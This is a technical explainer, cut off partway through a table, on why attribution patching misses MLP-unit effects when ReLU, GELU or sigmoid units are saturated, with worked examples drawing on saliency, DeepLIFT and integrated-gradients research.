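# Gradient saturation in ReLU, GELU and SwiGLU units as a source of attribution false negatives

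## What does attribution patching estimate, and what counts as a false negative?

Attribution patching estimates how much each internal part of a language model matters for a particular answer. A researcher runs the model on two prompts and wants to know how the output on the first would change if one internal value were replaced with its value on the second. Running this experiment separately for every internal value is slow, so attribution patching uses gradients to approximate all the results in a single calculation.

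The approximation is known to underestimate some effects that run through a language model's MLP units, where much of its computation happens. When a unit is off, the slope through it is close to zero, so a change that would turn the unit on can have a large effect and still get an estimate near zero.

### The MLP layer

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token position, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a running sum to which each layer adds the output of an attention block, which moves information between positions, and then the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each position separately.

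The MLP block takes the residual-stream vector x, after a rescaling step, and multiplies it by a matrix to get one number per unit. It applies the same nonlinear function φ to each of these numbers. A second matrix, the output projection, then turns the results back into a vector of the residual stream's size. For a single unit with input weights w, bias b and output weights u, this comes to:

z = w · x + b (the pre-activation)

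h = φ(z) (the post-activation)

h × u (what the unit adds to the residual stream)

Without φ, the two matrices would be equivalent to one, and the block could only compute weighted sums. Common choices for φ are ReLU, which returns zero for every negative input, and GELU, a smooth function with a similar shape. SwiGLU units pass only one of two projections through a nonlinear function, then multiply the two. Interpretability researchers usually call a unit a neuron and h its activation.

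These layers are wide, with 14,336 neurons each in Google's Gemma-2-9B and 25,600 in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*). Studying individual neurons is still useful because it can yield smaller circuits, meaning small sets of components that together carry a behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that circuits of individual neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP block's output. Roughly a hundred neurons were enough to control whether the model chose a singular or a plural verb.

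### Replacing one node at a time

A node is any internal quantity that a researcher can replace, such as a neuron, an attention head's output, or a whole residual-stream vector. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes.

Activation patching measures what a node does by replacing it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome", and the contrasting prompt "The Louvre is in". Suppose the Colosseum answer is the one to explain. Then the model's pass over that prompt is the clean run, and its pass over the Louvre prompt is the source run, which supplies the replacements. The experiment goes like this:

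1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one node with its stored value and let the model compute everything after that node afresh.
3. Record the change in some metric of the output, for example the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". (A logit is the model's raw score for a candidate next token.)
4. Repeat for the next node.

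Let c be the node's value on the clean run and s its value on the source run. Write f(v) for the metric on the clean prompt when the node holds the value v and the rest of the model follows from it. The patching effect of the node is then

f(s) − f(c).

Patching can detect only nodes whose values differ between the two prompts. If both prompts are in English, a node that encodes the language has the same value in both runs, so its measured effect is zero, however much the model relies on it.

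Step 4 is slow because every node needs its own forward pass. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, or about 2.6 million at each position. Averaging over many prompt pairs multiplies the number of passes. Zhang and colleagues needed between 53 and 125 seconds, depending on the task, to patch every neuron in one layer of the much smaller Gemma-2-9B for one prompt, compared with about 0.3 seconds for attribution patching.

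### The linear estimate

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, starts from the thought that a patch is a small, local change, so that a straight-line approximation of the model should give about the same result. In symbols this is a Taylor expansion of f around the clean value:

f(s) = f(c) + f′(c)(s − c) + ½ f″(c)(s − c)² + …

Keep the first-order term, drop the rest, and subtract f(c) from both sides. What remains on the right is the attribution patching score, or AtP score:

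AtP = (s − c) × f′(c)

For a node that is a vector, f′(c) is a gradient and the multiplication is a dot product.

Attribution patching is fast because one backward pass on the clean run gives the slope f′(c) for every node. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, works backwards from the output and calculates the derivative of the metric with respect to every intermediate value. Two forward passes, one per prompt, give all the values of c and s, and the rest is subtraction and multiplication. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, regardless of the number of nodes. Patching every attention head of GPT-2 XL individually at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, so attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster.

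The error is the sum of the dropped terms. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) writes it, for a smooth f, as the second-order term plus a remainder, both of which vanish if f is linear. The error can also be expressed without assuming f is smooth. The patching effect equals (s − c) times the secant slope, which is the change in f between c and s divided by s − c. AtP uses the slope at c instead. If f is a straight line between the two points, the slopes agree and the score is exact.

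A toy case shows this. Take two units with post-activations h₁ and h₂, and let everything after them be linear, so that the metric ("Paris" minus "Rome") is

m = 2h₁ − 3h₂ + 4.

On the clean run, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2, so m = −2 and the model scores "Rome" higher. On the source run, h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1.5.

| Node | Clean value | Source value | Slope of m | AtP score | m after patching | Patching effect |
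|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 4 | 4 − (−2) = 6 |
| h₂ | 2 | 1.5 | −3 | −0.5 × −3 = 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5 |

The scores match the effects exactly. Patching both nodes together moves m from −2 to 5.5, and this change of 7.5 is the sum of their scores.

AtP estimates the first unit's effect correctly even though the unit is off on the clean run, because the node is the post-activation, which lies after the unit's nonlinear function. If the node were the pre-activation z₁, the measured effect would still be 6, since restoring the source value of z₁ restores the source value of h₁. But by the chain rule, the gradient would gain an extra factor φ′(z₁), the slope of the nonlinear function at the clean value, and if that slope is zero, the score is zero. Kramár and colleagues define their neuron nodes after the nonlinear function for this reason. This keeps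 the slope of a neuron's own φ out of its score, but the slopes of units in later layers still enter the gradient. An attention head or a residual-stream vector may act on the output mainly through such units.

### Which run supplies the gradient

The slope in the formula is computed on the run that receives the patch. If we swap the two prompts, the slope comes from the other end of the interval. In the toy case this only flips signs, because a straight line has one slope. In a real model the slopes at c and s can differ greatly, and a unit that is off in one run may be on in the other.

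Papers use the labels "clean" and "corrupted" inconsistently. Nanda patches values from the clean prompt into the corrupted one and takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt, while Kramár and colleagues do the reverse. Zhang and Wang follow Nanda's convention, but a few months later they used the reverse in a paper with Zheng. So whether a statement like "AtP misses units that are off on the clean prompt" is true depends on the paper's convention. It is safest to check which run receives the patch and treat that one as the clean run.

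The measured effect depends on the direction of patching, so computing the score in both directions and keeping the larger would conflate two different effects. Noising, which patches corrupted values into a clean prompt, tests whether a node is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising, which patches clean values into a corrupted prompt, tests whether the node is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component C that is active only if both A and B are. Knocking out A alone breaks the behaviour in a run where all three are active, but restoring A alone does nothing in a run where none is active, because B is still missing. A score of zero for A is therefore a false negative in the first experiment but correct in the second. If C needs only one of A and B, the pattern reverses.

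### False negatives

A false negative is a node with a large measured patching effect and an AtP score near zero. The patching effect is f(s) − f(c), measured for that node alone and for the chosen pair of runs. Activation patching can itself miss important nodes, so this effect is not a measure of a node's overall importance. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which are attention heads that take over when another head fails, and cite a case where the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss. A head with such a backup can have a modest patching effect even though the model normally depends on it. A modest AtP score for that head would not be a false negative, because it would match the patching effect.

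We can choose a cutoff for "large" and "near zero" by looking at how people use the scores. Kramár and colleagues sort the nodes by the absolute value of their scores, then run real activation patching from the top of the list down, a step they call verification. Nanda recommends this too. A node with an effect of 6 and a score of 3 probably still ranks high enough for someone to check it, so the low score does little harm, but a node with the same effect and a score of 0.01 probably ranks too low.

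This is also why false positives take much less compute to catch than false negatives. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) gradually moved the value of one high-scoring connection between two components towards the corrupted input. The metric climbed steeply at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope overestimated the effect of the full replacement. But a false positive like that sits at the top of the list, where one forward pass exposes it. On the Gemma-2-9B timings above, a check takes between four and nine milliseconds.

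No such check catches a false negative, because a missed node's score looks like the scores of nodes that really do nothing. The only certain way to tell them apart is to patch them all, which AtP is meant to avoid. On the Chinchilla prompt, verifying the top 10,000 nodes would leave more than 99.999 per cent of all nodes unmeasured. Later analysis then omits the missed node. Arora and colleagues, for instance, build their circuits from the k nodes with the highest attribution scores. They use gradient-based scores other than AtP, but whatever the score, a node that ranks too low is left out of the circuit and the resulting explanation.

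Kramár and colleagues identify two common causes of false negatives. The first is cancellation. A node can affect the output along several paths with opposite signs, and if the contributions nearly cancel, a small error in one of them can bring the estimated total close to zero. The second is saturation. A unit is saturated when its input lies in a flat region, where the function's slope is zero or close to it, so small changes in input hardly change its output. If the unit is saturated on the clean run and the patch carries it out of the flat region, the slope at c does not show what happens at s. Nanda had already described this case, with the negative tail of GELU as one example. He was less worried about patches that push a unit into saturation, because the linear estimate then tends to overstate the unit's importance, which verification can correct.

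## What was the original saturation objection to gradient saliency?

Attribution patching's trouble with flat regions also affected an older use of gradients. In the 2010s, researchers used gradients to find which pixels mattered to an image classifier's decision. In 2016, two groups objected that the gradient can be zero for a pixel that matters. Their toy examples look alike but contain two different problems, only one of which makes attribution patching miss a node.

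### From saliency maps to gradient times input

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, which gives an image I the score w · I + b. The size of each weight in w shows how strongly the score depends on the matching pixel. A deep network is not linear, so they approximated it near the given image by a first-order Taylor expansion, in which the gradient of the score takes the place of w. The saliency map is the absolute value of this gradient at each pixel, and computing it takes a single backward pass. Combined with colour segmentation, the maps located objects in a 2013 competition with an error of 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, although the network was trained without object positions.

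A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, not how much the pixel contributed to it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments that will be worth a total of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ in ten years, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts invested. The gradient is larger for the second investment. But if someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives these two amounts.

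*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) described gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how the output changes when the input is set to zero. Apart from the sign, this is the AtP formula with a source value of zero.

### Two toy networks with a zero gradient

The same paper raised the saturation objection. A ReLU that is not firing has a gradient of zero, but its inactivity can still be informative. In the paper's example, a network outputs 0.5 when both its inputs are 0, and 0.1 when both are −1. The activation of a hidden ReLU falls from 2 at the first point to 0 at the second. The ReLU is then off, so both inputs have a gradient of zero even though they lowered the output.

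A year later, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, gave a simpler network with inputs i₁ and i₂:

h = max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂)

y = 1 − h

With both inputs at 1, the ReLU's pre-activation is −1, so h = 0 and y = 1. With both at 0, h = 1 and y = 0. The inputs account for the whole difference in y, but at (1, 1) the ReLU is in its flat region, so the gradients of y with respect to both inputs are zero.

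If (1, 1) is the clean run and (0, 0) is the source run, patching i₁ alone raises the pre-activation from −1 to 0, so h stays at 0 and y stays at 1. The same happens with i₂. Both inputs have AtP scores of zero and patching effects of zero, so neither is a false negative. Shrikumar and colleagues presented the network as a problem for perturbation methods as well as for gradients, and activation patching is a perturbation method. Their objection therefore applies to the patching effects that attribution patching estimates, and a more accurate estimate would not resolve it.

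The one-input example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) is different:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

At x = 2 the output is 1 and the slope is 0. Replacing x with 0 changes the output to 0, so the patching effect is −1. The AtP score is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0, which is a false negative.

Both networks apply the same function f, with y = f(i₁ + i₂) in the two-input network. In both, the total input starts at 2, and f is flat until the total falls to 1. Replacing x lowers the total to 0, so y falls by 1. Replacing i₁ lowers the total only to 1, so y doesn't change until i₂ is also replaced, when it falls by 1. Both networks are saturated, but the two-input network is also redundant, because either input alone is enough to keep y at 1.

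Whether a saturated input is also redundant depends on the input values. If i₁ = 1 and i₂ = 0.5, the ReLU is still off and both gradients are zero. Setting i₂ to 0 still leaves y unchanged, but setting i₁ to 0 now lowers y to 0.5, so i₁ has become a false negative.

Redundancy, which philosophers of causation call overdetermination, is a problem for any method that changes one component at a time. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that such methods systematically miss redundant causes in neural networks, where redundancy is common. Reversing the direction of patching can help, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example of a component that needs only one of two others. When values from (1, 1) are patched into (0, 0), patching either input alone raises y to 1. The ReLU is on at (0, 0), so AtP correctly gives each input a score of 1.

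### How common saturation was in trained networks

Toy networks show only that saturation can happen. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) looked for it in Inception, a 22-layer image classifier. For a photograph that the network labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.994, most of the high-gradient pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the score slightly, to 0.997, so the classification did not depend on them.

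The researchers then took 30 random images and scaled the brightness of each from zero up to its normal value. Each image's score rose and then levelled off, usually by the time the image reached about a fifth of its normal brightness. The raw scores and the activations of intermediate layers levelled off too, so the softmax function, which turns raw scores into probabilities and cannot output more than 1, was not the only cause. The researchers suspected that gradients saturate once a network has learned a feature well, which would make the problem worst for the features the network relies on most.

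The same thing happened in a small LSTM language model (a recurrent network that predates transformers). After "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave "than" a probability of 0.53, but the gradient-based score for "more" was −0.0009. Integrated gradients, the proposed alternative, gave "more" a score of 0.66. The plots for the language model show only probabilities, so the softmax may explain some of their flatness.

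Other networks saturated less. In a model that predicts whether a molecule will bind to a target, the flat stretch covered only the last tenth of the scaling. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, and concluded that saturation was probably uncommon there. So the toy examples don't show how often gradients fail in a given model.

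### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, replaces slopes at a point with differences between two runs. The user chooses a reference input, runs the network on it, and records the activation of every neuron. For a neuron x with reference activation x⁰, the difference from reference is Δx = x − x⁰. DeepLIFT then divides the difference in an output t among the neurons that determine it, so that the contributions C add up exactly:

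Σᵢ C(Δxᵢ, Δt) = Δt

The paper calls this property summation-to-delta. A multiplier is a contribution per unit of difference:

m(Δx, Δt) = C(Δx, Δt) / Δx

Multipliers follow a chain rule of the same form as the one for derivatives. If x affects t through neurons yⱼ, then

m(Δx, Δt) = Σⱼ m(Δx, Δyⱼ) × m(Δyⱼ, Δt)

so one backward pass can compute them for the entire network. In a linear step the multiplier is simply the weight. For a function with one input, such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to Δoutput / Δinput. This is the secant slope between the reference and the actual value, as Ancona and colleagues spell out. It can be well above zero where the derivative is zero.

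In the two-input network, moving from the reference (0, 0) to (1, 1) changes the ReLU's pre-activation from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. Its multiplier is therefore (−1)/(−2) = ½, although its derivative at (1, 1) is 0. The steps before and after the ReLU each have a multiplier of −1, so the chain rule gives each input a multiplier of (−1) × ½ × (−1) = ½. Each input changed by 1 and so contributes ½, and the two contributions add up to Δy = 1. (The paper places the zero derivative between h and y, where it reports a multiplier of −1. But y = 1 − h has a derivative of −1 everywhere, so the zero derivative must be the ReLU's.) In the one-input network the multiplier is also ½, and x changed by 2, so x gets the full contribution of 1.

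The pass over the reference input corresponds to the source run in activation patching. It supplies a second value for every internal quantity, and Δx is the difference c − s, which is AtP's difference with the sign reversed. Saliency researchers usually want a neutral second input, such as a black image or a text whose word vectors are all zero, whereas language-model researchers usually pick a real prompt that differs in one respect, such as the Louvre prompt paired with the Colosseum prompt. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. For DNA, they used either average letter frequencies or shuffled copies of the sequence.

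### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed axioms that they thought every attribution method should satisfy. The axiom that concerns saturation is sensitivity. If an input and a baseline (their word for a reference) differ in one feature and the network's outputs for them differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. The gradient violates this axiom in the one-input network.

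Integrated gradients satisfies it by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. For feature i of a network F,

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the attributions of all features add up to F(x) − F(x′). This property, completeness, is the counterpart of summation-to-delta. It also implies sensitivity, because a feature that is the only one to differ must receive the whole change.

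In the one-input network, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. In the two-input network, both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. Their sum passes 1 at the halfway point, where the ReLU switches off, so the average gradient is again ½ and each input gets 1 × ½ = ½. These attributions match DeepLIFT's but take more computation. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 gradient evaluations to approximate the integral, and up to 1,000 for a translation model.

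They preferred integrated gradients because DeepLIFT can give different answers for two networks that compute the same function. Their example is the pair

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

which have equal outputs for all inputs. With a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (3, 1), the Rescale rule gives x₁ and x₂ contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network, but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. The cause is that secant slopes, unlike derivatives, do not in general obey the chain rule across several variables. This is a serious objection if the aim is to explain a function from the outside. It has less force in work on circuits, where the internal structure is what researchers want to describe.

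### Joint and single replacement

Neither method estimates the effect of replacing one node. Both divide up the effect of replacing everything at once, and the answers can differ in either direction. The function min(i₁, i₂) shows the second direction. Shrikumar and colleagues build it from a ReLU:

min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

The input here is (1, 3) and the reference is (0, 0). Each score below describes a move from the input to the reference, with signs reversed where necessary.

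| Function | Move | Node | Effect of replacing it alone | Gradient × difference | Rescale rule | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 2 to 0 | x | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂) | (1, 1) to (0, 0) | i₁ | 0 | 0 | −½ | −½ |
| | | i₂ | 0 | 0 | −½ | −½ |
| min(i₁, i₂) | (1, 3) to (0, 0) | i₁ | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| | | i₂ | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three methods give a false negative in the last row. The ReLU's pre-activation is −2 at the input and 0 at the reference, and it never rises above 0 on the line between them, so the secant slope and the average gradient are both zero. Replacing i₂ alone raises the pre-activation to 1 and switches the ReLU on. A single replacement mixes the two runs, and a unit that is off in both runs can be on in the mixture.

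Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, so that both inputs of a minimum would get credit. It treats positive and negative influences on a unit separately, and gives i₁ and i₂ half the minimum each. They also saw the problem in a network trained to detect whether two DNA patterns were both present. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule all sometimes missed one of the patterns, and using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this.

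Ancona and colleagues give the exact relation between replacing one feature and replacing features jointly. The effect of replacing one feature is also an average gradient times a difference, but the average runs along a path on which only that feature changes. Integrated gradients along that path would equal the patching effect, but every node would need its own path, while patching a node directly takes only one forward pass. They also prove that no method they studied can match the effects of replacing feature sets of every size unless the network behaves linearly, because one number per feature cannot describe interactions.

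The axioms do not determine which kind of replacement to consider. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the only path method that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each such uniqueness result assumes a class of methods and a path in advance.

*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) measured a further weakness of path averaging in large networks, using 2,500 images. In Inception-v3, the class score had completed 90 per cent of its change by α = 0.28 on average. Attributions from the flat remainder of the path were still about 2.5 times as large (in Euclidean norm) as those from the steep part. The flat stretch adds nothing in the toy networks, where a closed ReLU blocks the gradient completely, but a real network's output can also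 be flat because large positive and negative contributions cancel. Leaving out the flat stretch gave attributions that agreed better with the effects of deleting pixels.

### From inputs to neurons

All these methods were first of all ways to score inputs. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients to hidden units by counting only the attribution that flows through a given neuron h. They call the result its conductance:

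Cond(h) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) × (∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

The conductances of all neurons in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′). The conductance paper's example of saturation has a hidden unit h = 2x followed by an output min(h, 1), which the paper misprints as a maximum. At x = 1, h is 2 and the output is capped at 1, so gradient times activation is 0. With a baseline of 0, the conductance of h is 1. Setting h alone to 0 would lower the output by 1, so the zero from gradient times activation is a false negative at an internal node, of the same kind that affects attribution patching.

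Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the sum over inputs is unnecessary. Conductance equals

Cond(h) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) × (dh/dα) dα

which is a path integral through the layer's own activations. In practice they add up, over n steps, the gradient at each step times the change in h since the previous step. With n = 1, only the gradient at the actual input remains, multiplied by the neuron's difference from its reference activation. That is the AtP score with the sign reversed, so attribution patching amounts to conductance computed in a single step.

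They also tested this one-step score, which they called gradient × difference-from-reference. In an MNIST classifier, they took the 10% of a layer's neurons that differed most from the reference run, set them all to their reference activations, and compared the change in output with the sum of the scores. In the second layer, the average error was 255.3 for the one-step score, 255.7 for conductance with 100 steps, and 145.7 for DeepLIFT with RevealCancel in the fully connected layers. Saturation evidently did little harm in this network, but they still cited it as the reason to avoid the one-step score in most cases.

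Dhamdhere and colleagues reported a result that seems to favour the gradient. They switched off single filters (groups of neurons that share weights) in an Inception-type network and compared the drop in the class score with several measures of importance. Gradient times activation had a correlation of 0.92 with the drop, and conductance only 0.79. In a sentiment classifier the correlations were 0.99 and 0.88. They called the gradient's advantage an artefact of removing filters one at a time, but it matters for attribution patching, where the score should predict the effect of a single replacement. However, the experiment could hardly have exposed the false negatives at issue, because in the image network they tested only the ten filters with the highest conductance for each image, and they always switched filters off, never on.

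## Where are ReLU and GELU units flat, and what does the gradient miss there?

The toy networks above produced false negatives because a ReLU was off at the point where the gradient was computed. Many language models use GELU instead, including GPT-2 and the Pythia family, both of which Zhang and Wang tested. For negative inputs, where a ReLU is off, a GELU's slope is usually small rather than zero, and over much of that range it is negative.

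### The two functions and their slopes

Both functions multiply the pre-activation z by a gate, a number between 0 and 1:

ReLU(z) = z × 1(z > 0)

GELU(z) = z × Φ(z)

Here 1(z > 0) is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random variable is at most z, so it rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at z = 0. In *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) arrived at the GELU formula from dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. If a unit passes on z with probability Φ(z) and otherwise outputs zero, its average output is zΦ(z).

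The slopes are

ReLU′(z) = 0 for z < 0, and 1 for z > 0

GELU′(z) = Φ(z) + zφ(z)

where φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) is now the standard normal density, not the generic nonlinear function that the symbol stood for earlier. At exactly zero the ReLU has no derivative, and software picks a value, usually 0.

A ReLU or GELU has a closed gate when its pre-activation z is zero or negative. A ReLU with a closed gate is saturated because its slope is zero for all such z. A GELU with a closed gate can still have a sizeable slope when z is near zero, such as ½ at z = 0 and 0.13 at z = −0.5.

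The GELU's slope has two terms because z affects the output in two ways. Raising z increases the number being multiplied, which contributes Φ(z), and also increases the gate value Φ(z) that multiplies it, which contributes zφ(z). When z is negative, the second term is negative because a larger gate value lets more of a negative number through. The two terms cancel at about z = −0.75, where the GELU reaches its minimum of about −0.17. Below this point the second term is larger in magnitude, so the slope is negative. As z rises from a large negative value, the output therefore falls from almost zero to about −0.17 before it climbs.

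*Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) derives GELU's second derivative, φ(z)(2 − z²), which is zero at z = ±√2. The slope is therefore most negative at z ≈ −1.41, where it is −0.13, and is only −0.000007 at z = −5. Because GELU′(z) + GELU′(−z) = 1, the slope peaks at 1.13 at z ≈ 1.41 and then falls towards 1 as z increases.

Despite the dip, the two functions never differ by more than 0.17. Hendrycks and Gimpel thought that the GELU's curvature and dip might help networks approximate complicated functions. Their GELU networks made slightly fewer errors than ReLU networks, for example 20.74 per cent against 21.77 per cent on CIFAR-100, a set of small images. Because of the dip, the gradient used for attribution can have the wrong sign.

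### Flat at one end or at both

Older networks mostly used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), or the similar tanh function. The sigmoid levels off at 0 and 1, and tanh at −1 and 1. A unit in one of these flat regions is saturated and passes back little gradient, which made training harder. Glorot and Bengio found in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* that saturated units could recover by themselves, but only slowly, which explained some of the plateaus seen in training.

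ReLU has no upper plateau, and its lower one is exactly flat. *Traversing the noise of dynamic mini-batch sub-sampled loss functions* (2019) calls this a "hard off", with both the value and the derivative at zero. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) reported that ReLU units trained as well as tanh units or better, and counted the true zeros as an advantage.

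With a sigmoid, attribution patching can miss a large change in either direction, because the slope is only 0.0066 at both −5 and 5. Moving z from −5 to 5 raises the output by 0.99, but the linear estimate is 0.07. Moving z back lowers the output by 0.99, but the estimate is −0.07. With a ReLU, attribution patching misses only the move from −5 to 5, because the slope at 5 is 1.

Transformers still have two-sided saturation in their attention heads. A head uses a softmax to set how much weight each earlier token gets. Kramár and colleagues point out that if a patch changes only one token's key (the vector that the head compares with its query), that token's weight is a sigmoid of how well the key matches the query. The gradient can therefore miss a token that already has nearly all the attention, as well as one that has almost none.

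### A GELU patched from −3 to 2

Take one GELU unit with a pre-activation of −3 on the clean run and 2 on the source run. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the metric rise by 1 whenever the unit's post-activation rises by 1, with nothing nonlinear in between. The node to patch is the pre-activation. The calculation is:

- **Output on the clean run:** −3 × Φ(−3) = −3 × 0.00135 = −0.004
- **Output after patching:** 2 × Φ(2) = 2 × 0.97725 = 1.954
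- **True change:** 1.954 − (−0.004) = 1.96
- **Slope at the clean value:** 0.00135 − 3 × 0.00443 = −0.012
- **Linear estimate:** 5 × (−0.012) = −0.06
- **Secant slope:** 1.96 / 5 = 0.39

The patch raises the metric by nearly 2, but attribution patching predicts a slight fall. The gradient is correct, since a tiny increase in z at −3 would lower the output, but it doesn't measure what happens when z changes by 5.

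Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, raise the same objection to gradients in language models. Their example is softplus, log(1 + e^z), another smooth version of ReLU. When z moves from −3 to 2, softplus rises by 2.08, but the linear estimate is 0.24. The estimate has the right sign because softplus always increases with z. Smoothing a ReLU therefore doesn't remove the underestimate, and the wrong sign in the GELU case comes from GELU's dip.

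Reproducing these figures requires knowing which version of GELU a model uses. Hendrycks and Gimpel also give two approximations that are faster to compute. The tanh version has a slope of −0.0116 at −3, close to the exact −0.0119, and again gives an estimate of −0.06. The cruder version, z times the sigmoid of 1.702z, has a slope of −0.025 there, which doubles the estimate to −0.12. The true change is about 1.95 or 1.96 in all three versions.

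### Four cases

Whether the gradient misestimates the effect of a pre-activation patch depends mainly on the unit's state before and after the patch. The table uses the same values, −3 and 2, for the two cases in which the unit changes state.

| Case | Clean z | Source z | ReLU estimate | ReLU true change | GELU estimate | GELU true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off to on | −3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.06 | 1.96 |
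| On to off | 2 | −3 | −5 | −2 | −5.43 | −1.96 |
| Off to off | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| On to on | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.09 | 1.04 |

When a ReLU unit goes from off to on, the gradient estimate is zero however strongly the source run activates the unit, which makes this case the false negative. The error is small if the source value is 0.1, because the true change is only 0.1. If the source value is 20, the estimate is still zero but the true change is 20.

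When a patch turns a unit off by moving its input from 2 to −3, the linear estimate extends the slope at 2, which is 1, all the way to −3. The real output stops falling at zero, so the estimate is 2.5 times too large for the ReLU and 2.8 times too large for the GELU. The overestimate is worst when a unit is barely on and the patch moves it far into the flat region. For a ReLU patched from 0.1 to −3, the estimate is −3.1 but the true change is −0.1. Such a node may rank far too high, though verification would reveal the error.

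If a unit is off (its input is negative) both before and after the patch, a ReLU's output stays at zero, and the gradient estimate is correctly zero. A GELU's output can change by at most 0.17, because it stays between −0.17 and 0 for all negative inputs. The estimate can be much larger than that if the clean input is close to zero. For a patch from −0.1 to −3, the slope of 0.42 at −0.1 gives an estimate of −1.22, but the true change is +0.04.

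When a unit is on both before and after the change, the gradient estimate is exact for a ReLU and close for a GELU, whose slope stays between 0.5 and 1.13 for positive inputs.

For a ReLU, the tangent line at the clean value is exact until z reaches zero, and beyond zero its error grows by 1 for every unit of distance. When a patch crosses zero, the error is therefore the distance from zero to the source value. It is 2 for the patch from −3 to 2, and 3 for the patch from 2 to −3. The clean value's distance from zero doesn't affect this error, so a unit that is only just off gets as poor an estimate as one far into the flat region.

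Swapping the two runs leaves the secant slope at 0.4 for the ReLU and 0.39 for the GELU. But the slope that attribution patching uses changes from 0 to 1 for the ReLU and from −0.012 to 1.085 for the GELU. Attribution patching can therefore give a false negative for a unit in one direction and overestimate its effect in the other. We should expect more false negatives from prompt pairs that mostly switch units on than from pairs that mostly switch them off.

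In one experiment, Kramár and colleagues found that their corrected version of attribution patching looked notably worse when they tested it by denoising than by noising. Pythia-12B had to name the person who receives something, such as a drink, in each sentence. They had no satisfactory explanation for the difference. Saturation in MLP units is one possible cause, but the nodes were parts of attention heads, so the result isn't specific evidence for it.

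### How the GELU's error depends on the clean value

A ReLU with a closed gate always gives an estimate of zero, but a GELU's estimate varies with its starting point. In the next table the source value is always 2.

| Clean z | GELU output | Slope | Estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.000001 | −0.000007 | −0.00005 | 1.95 |
| −3 | −0.004 | −0.012 | −0.06 | 1.96 |
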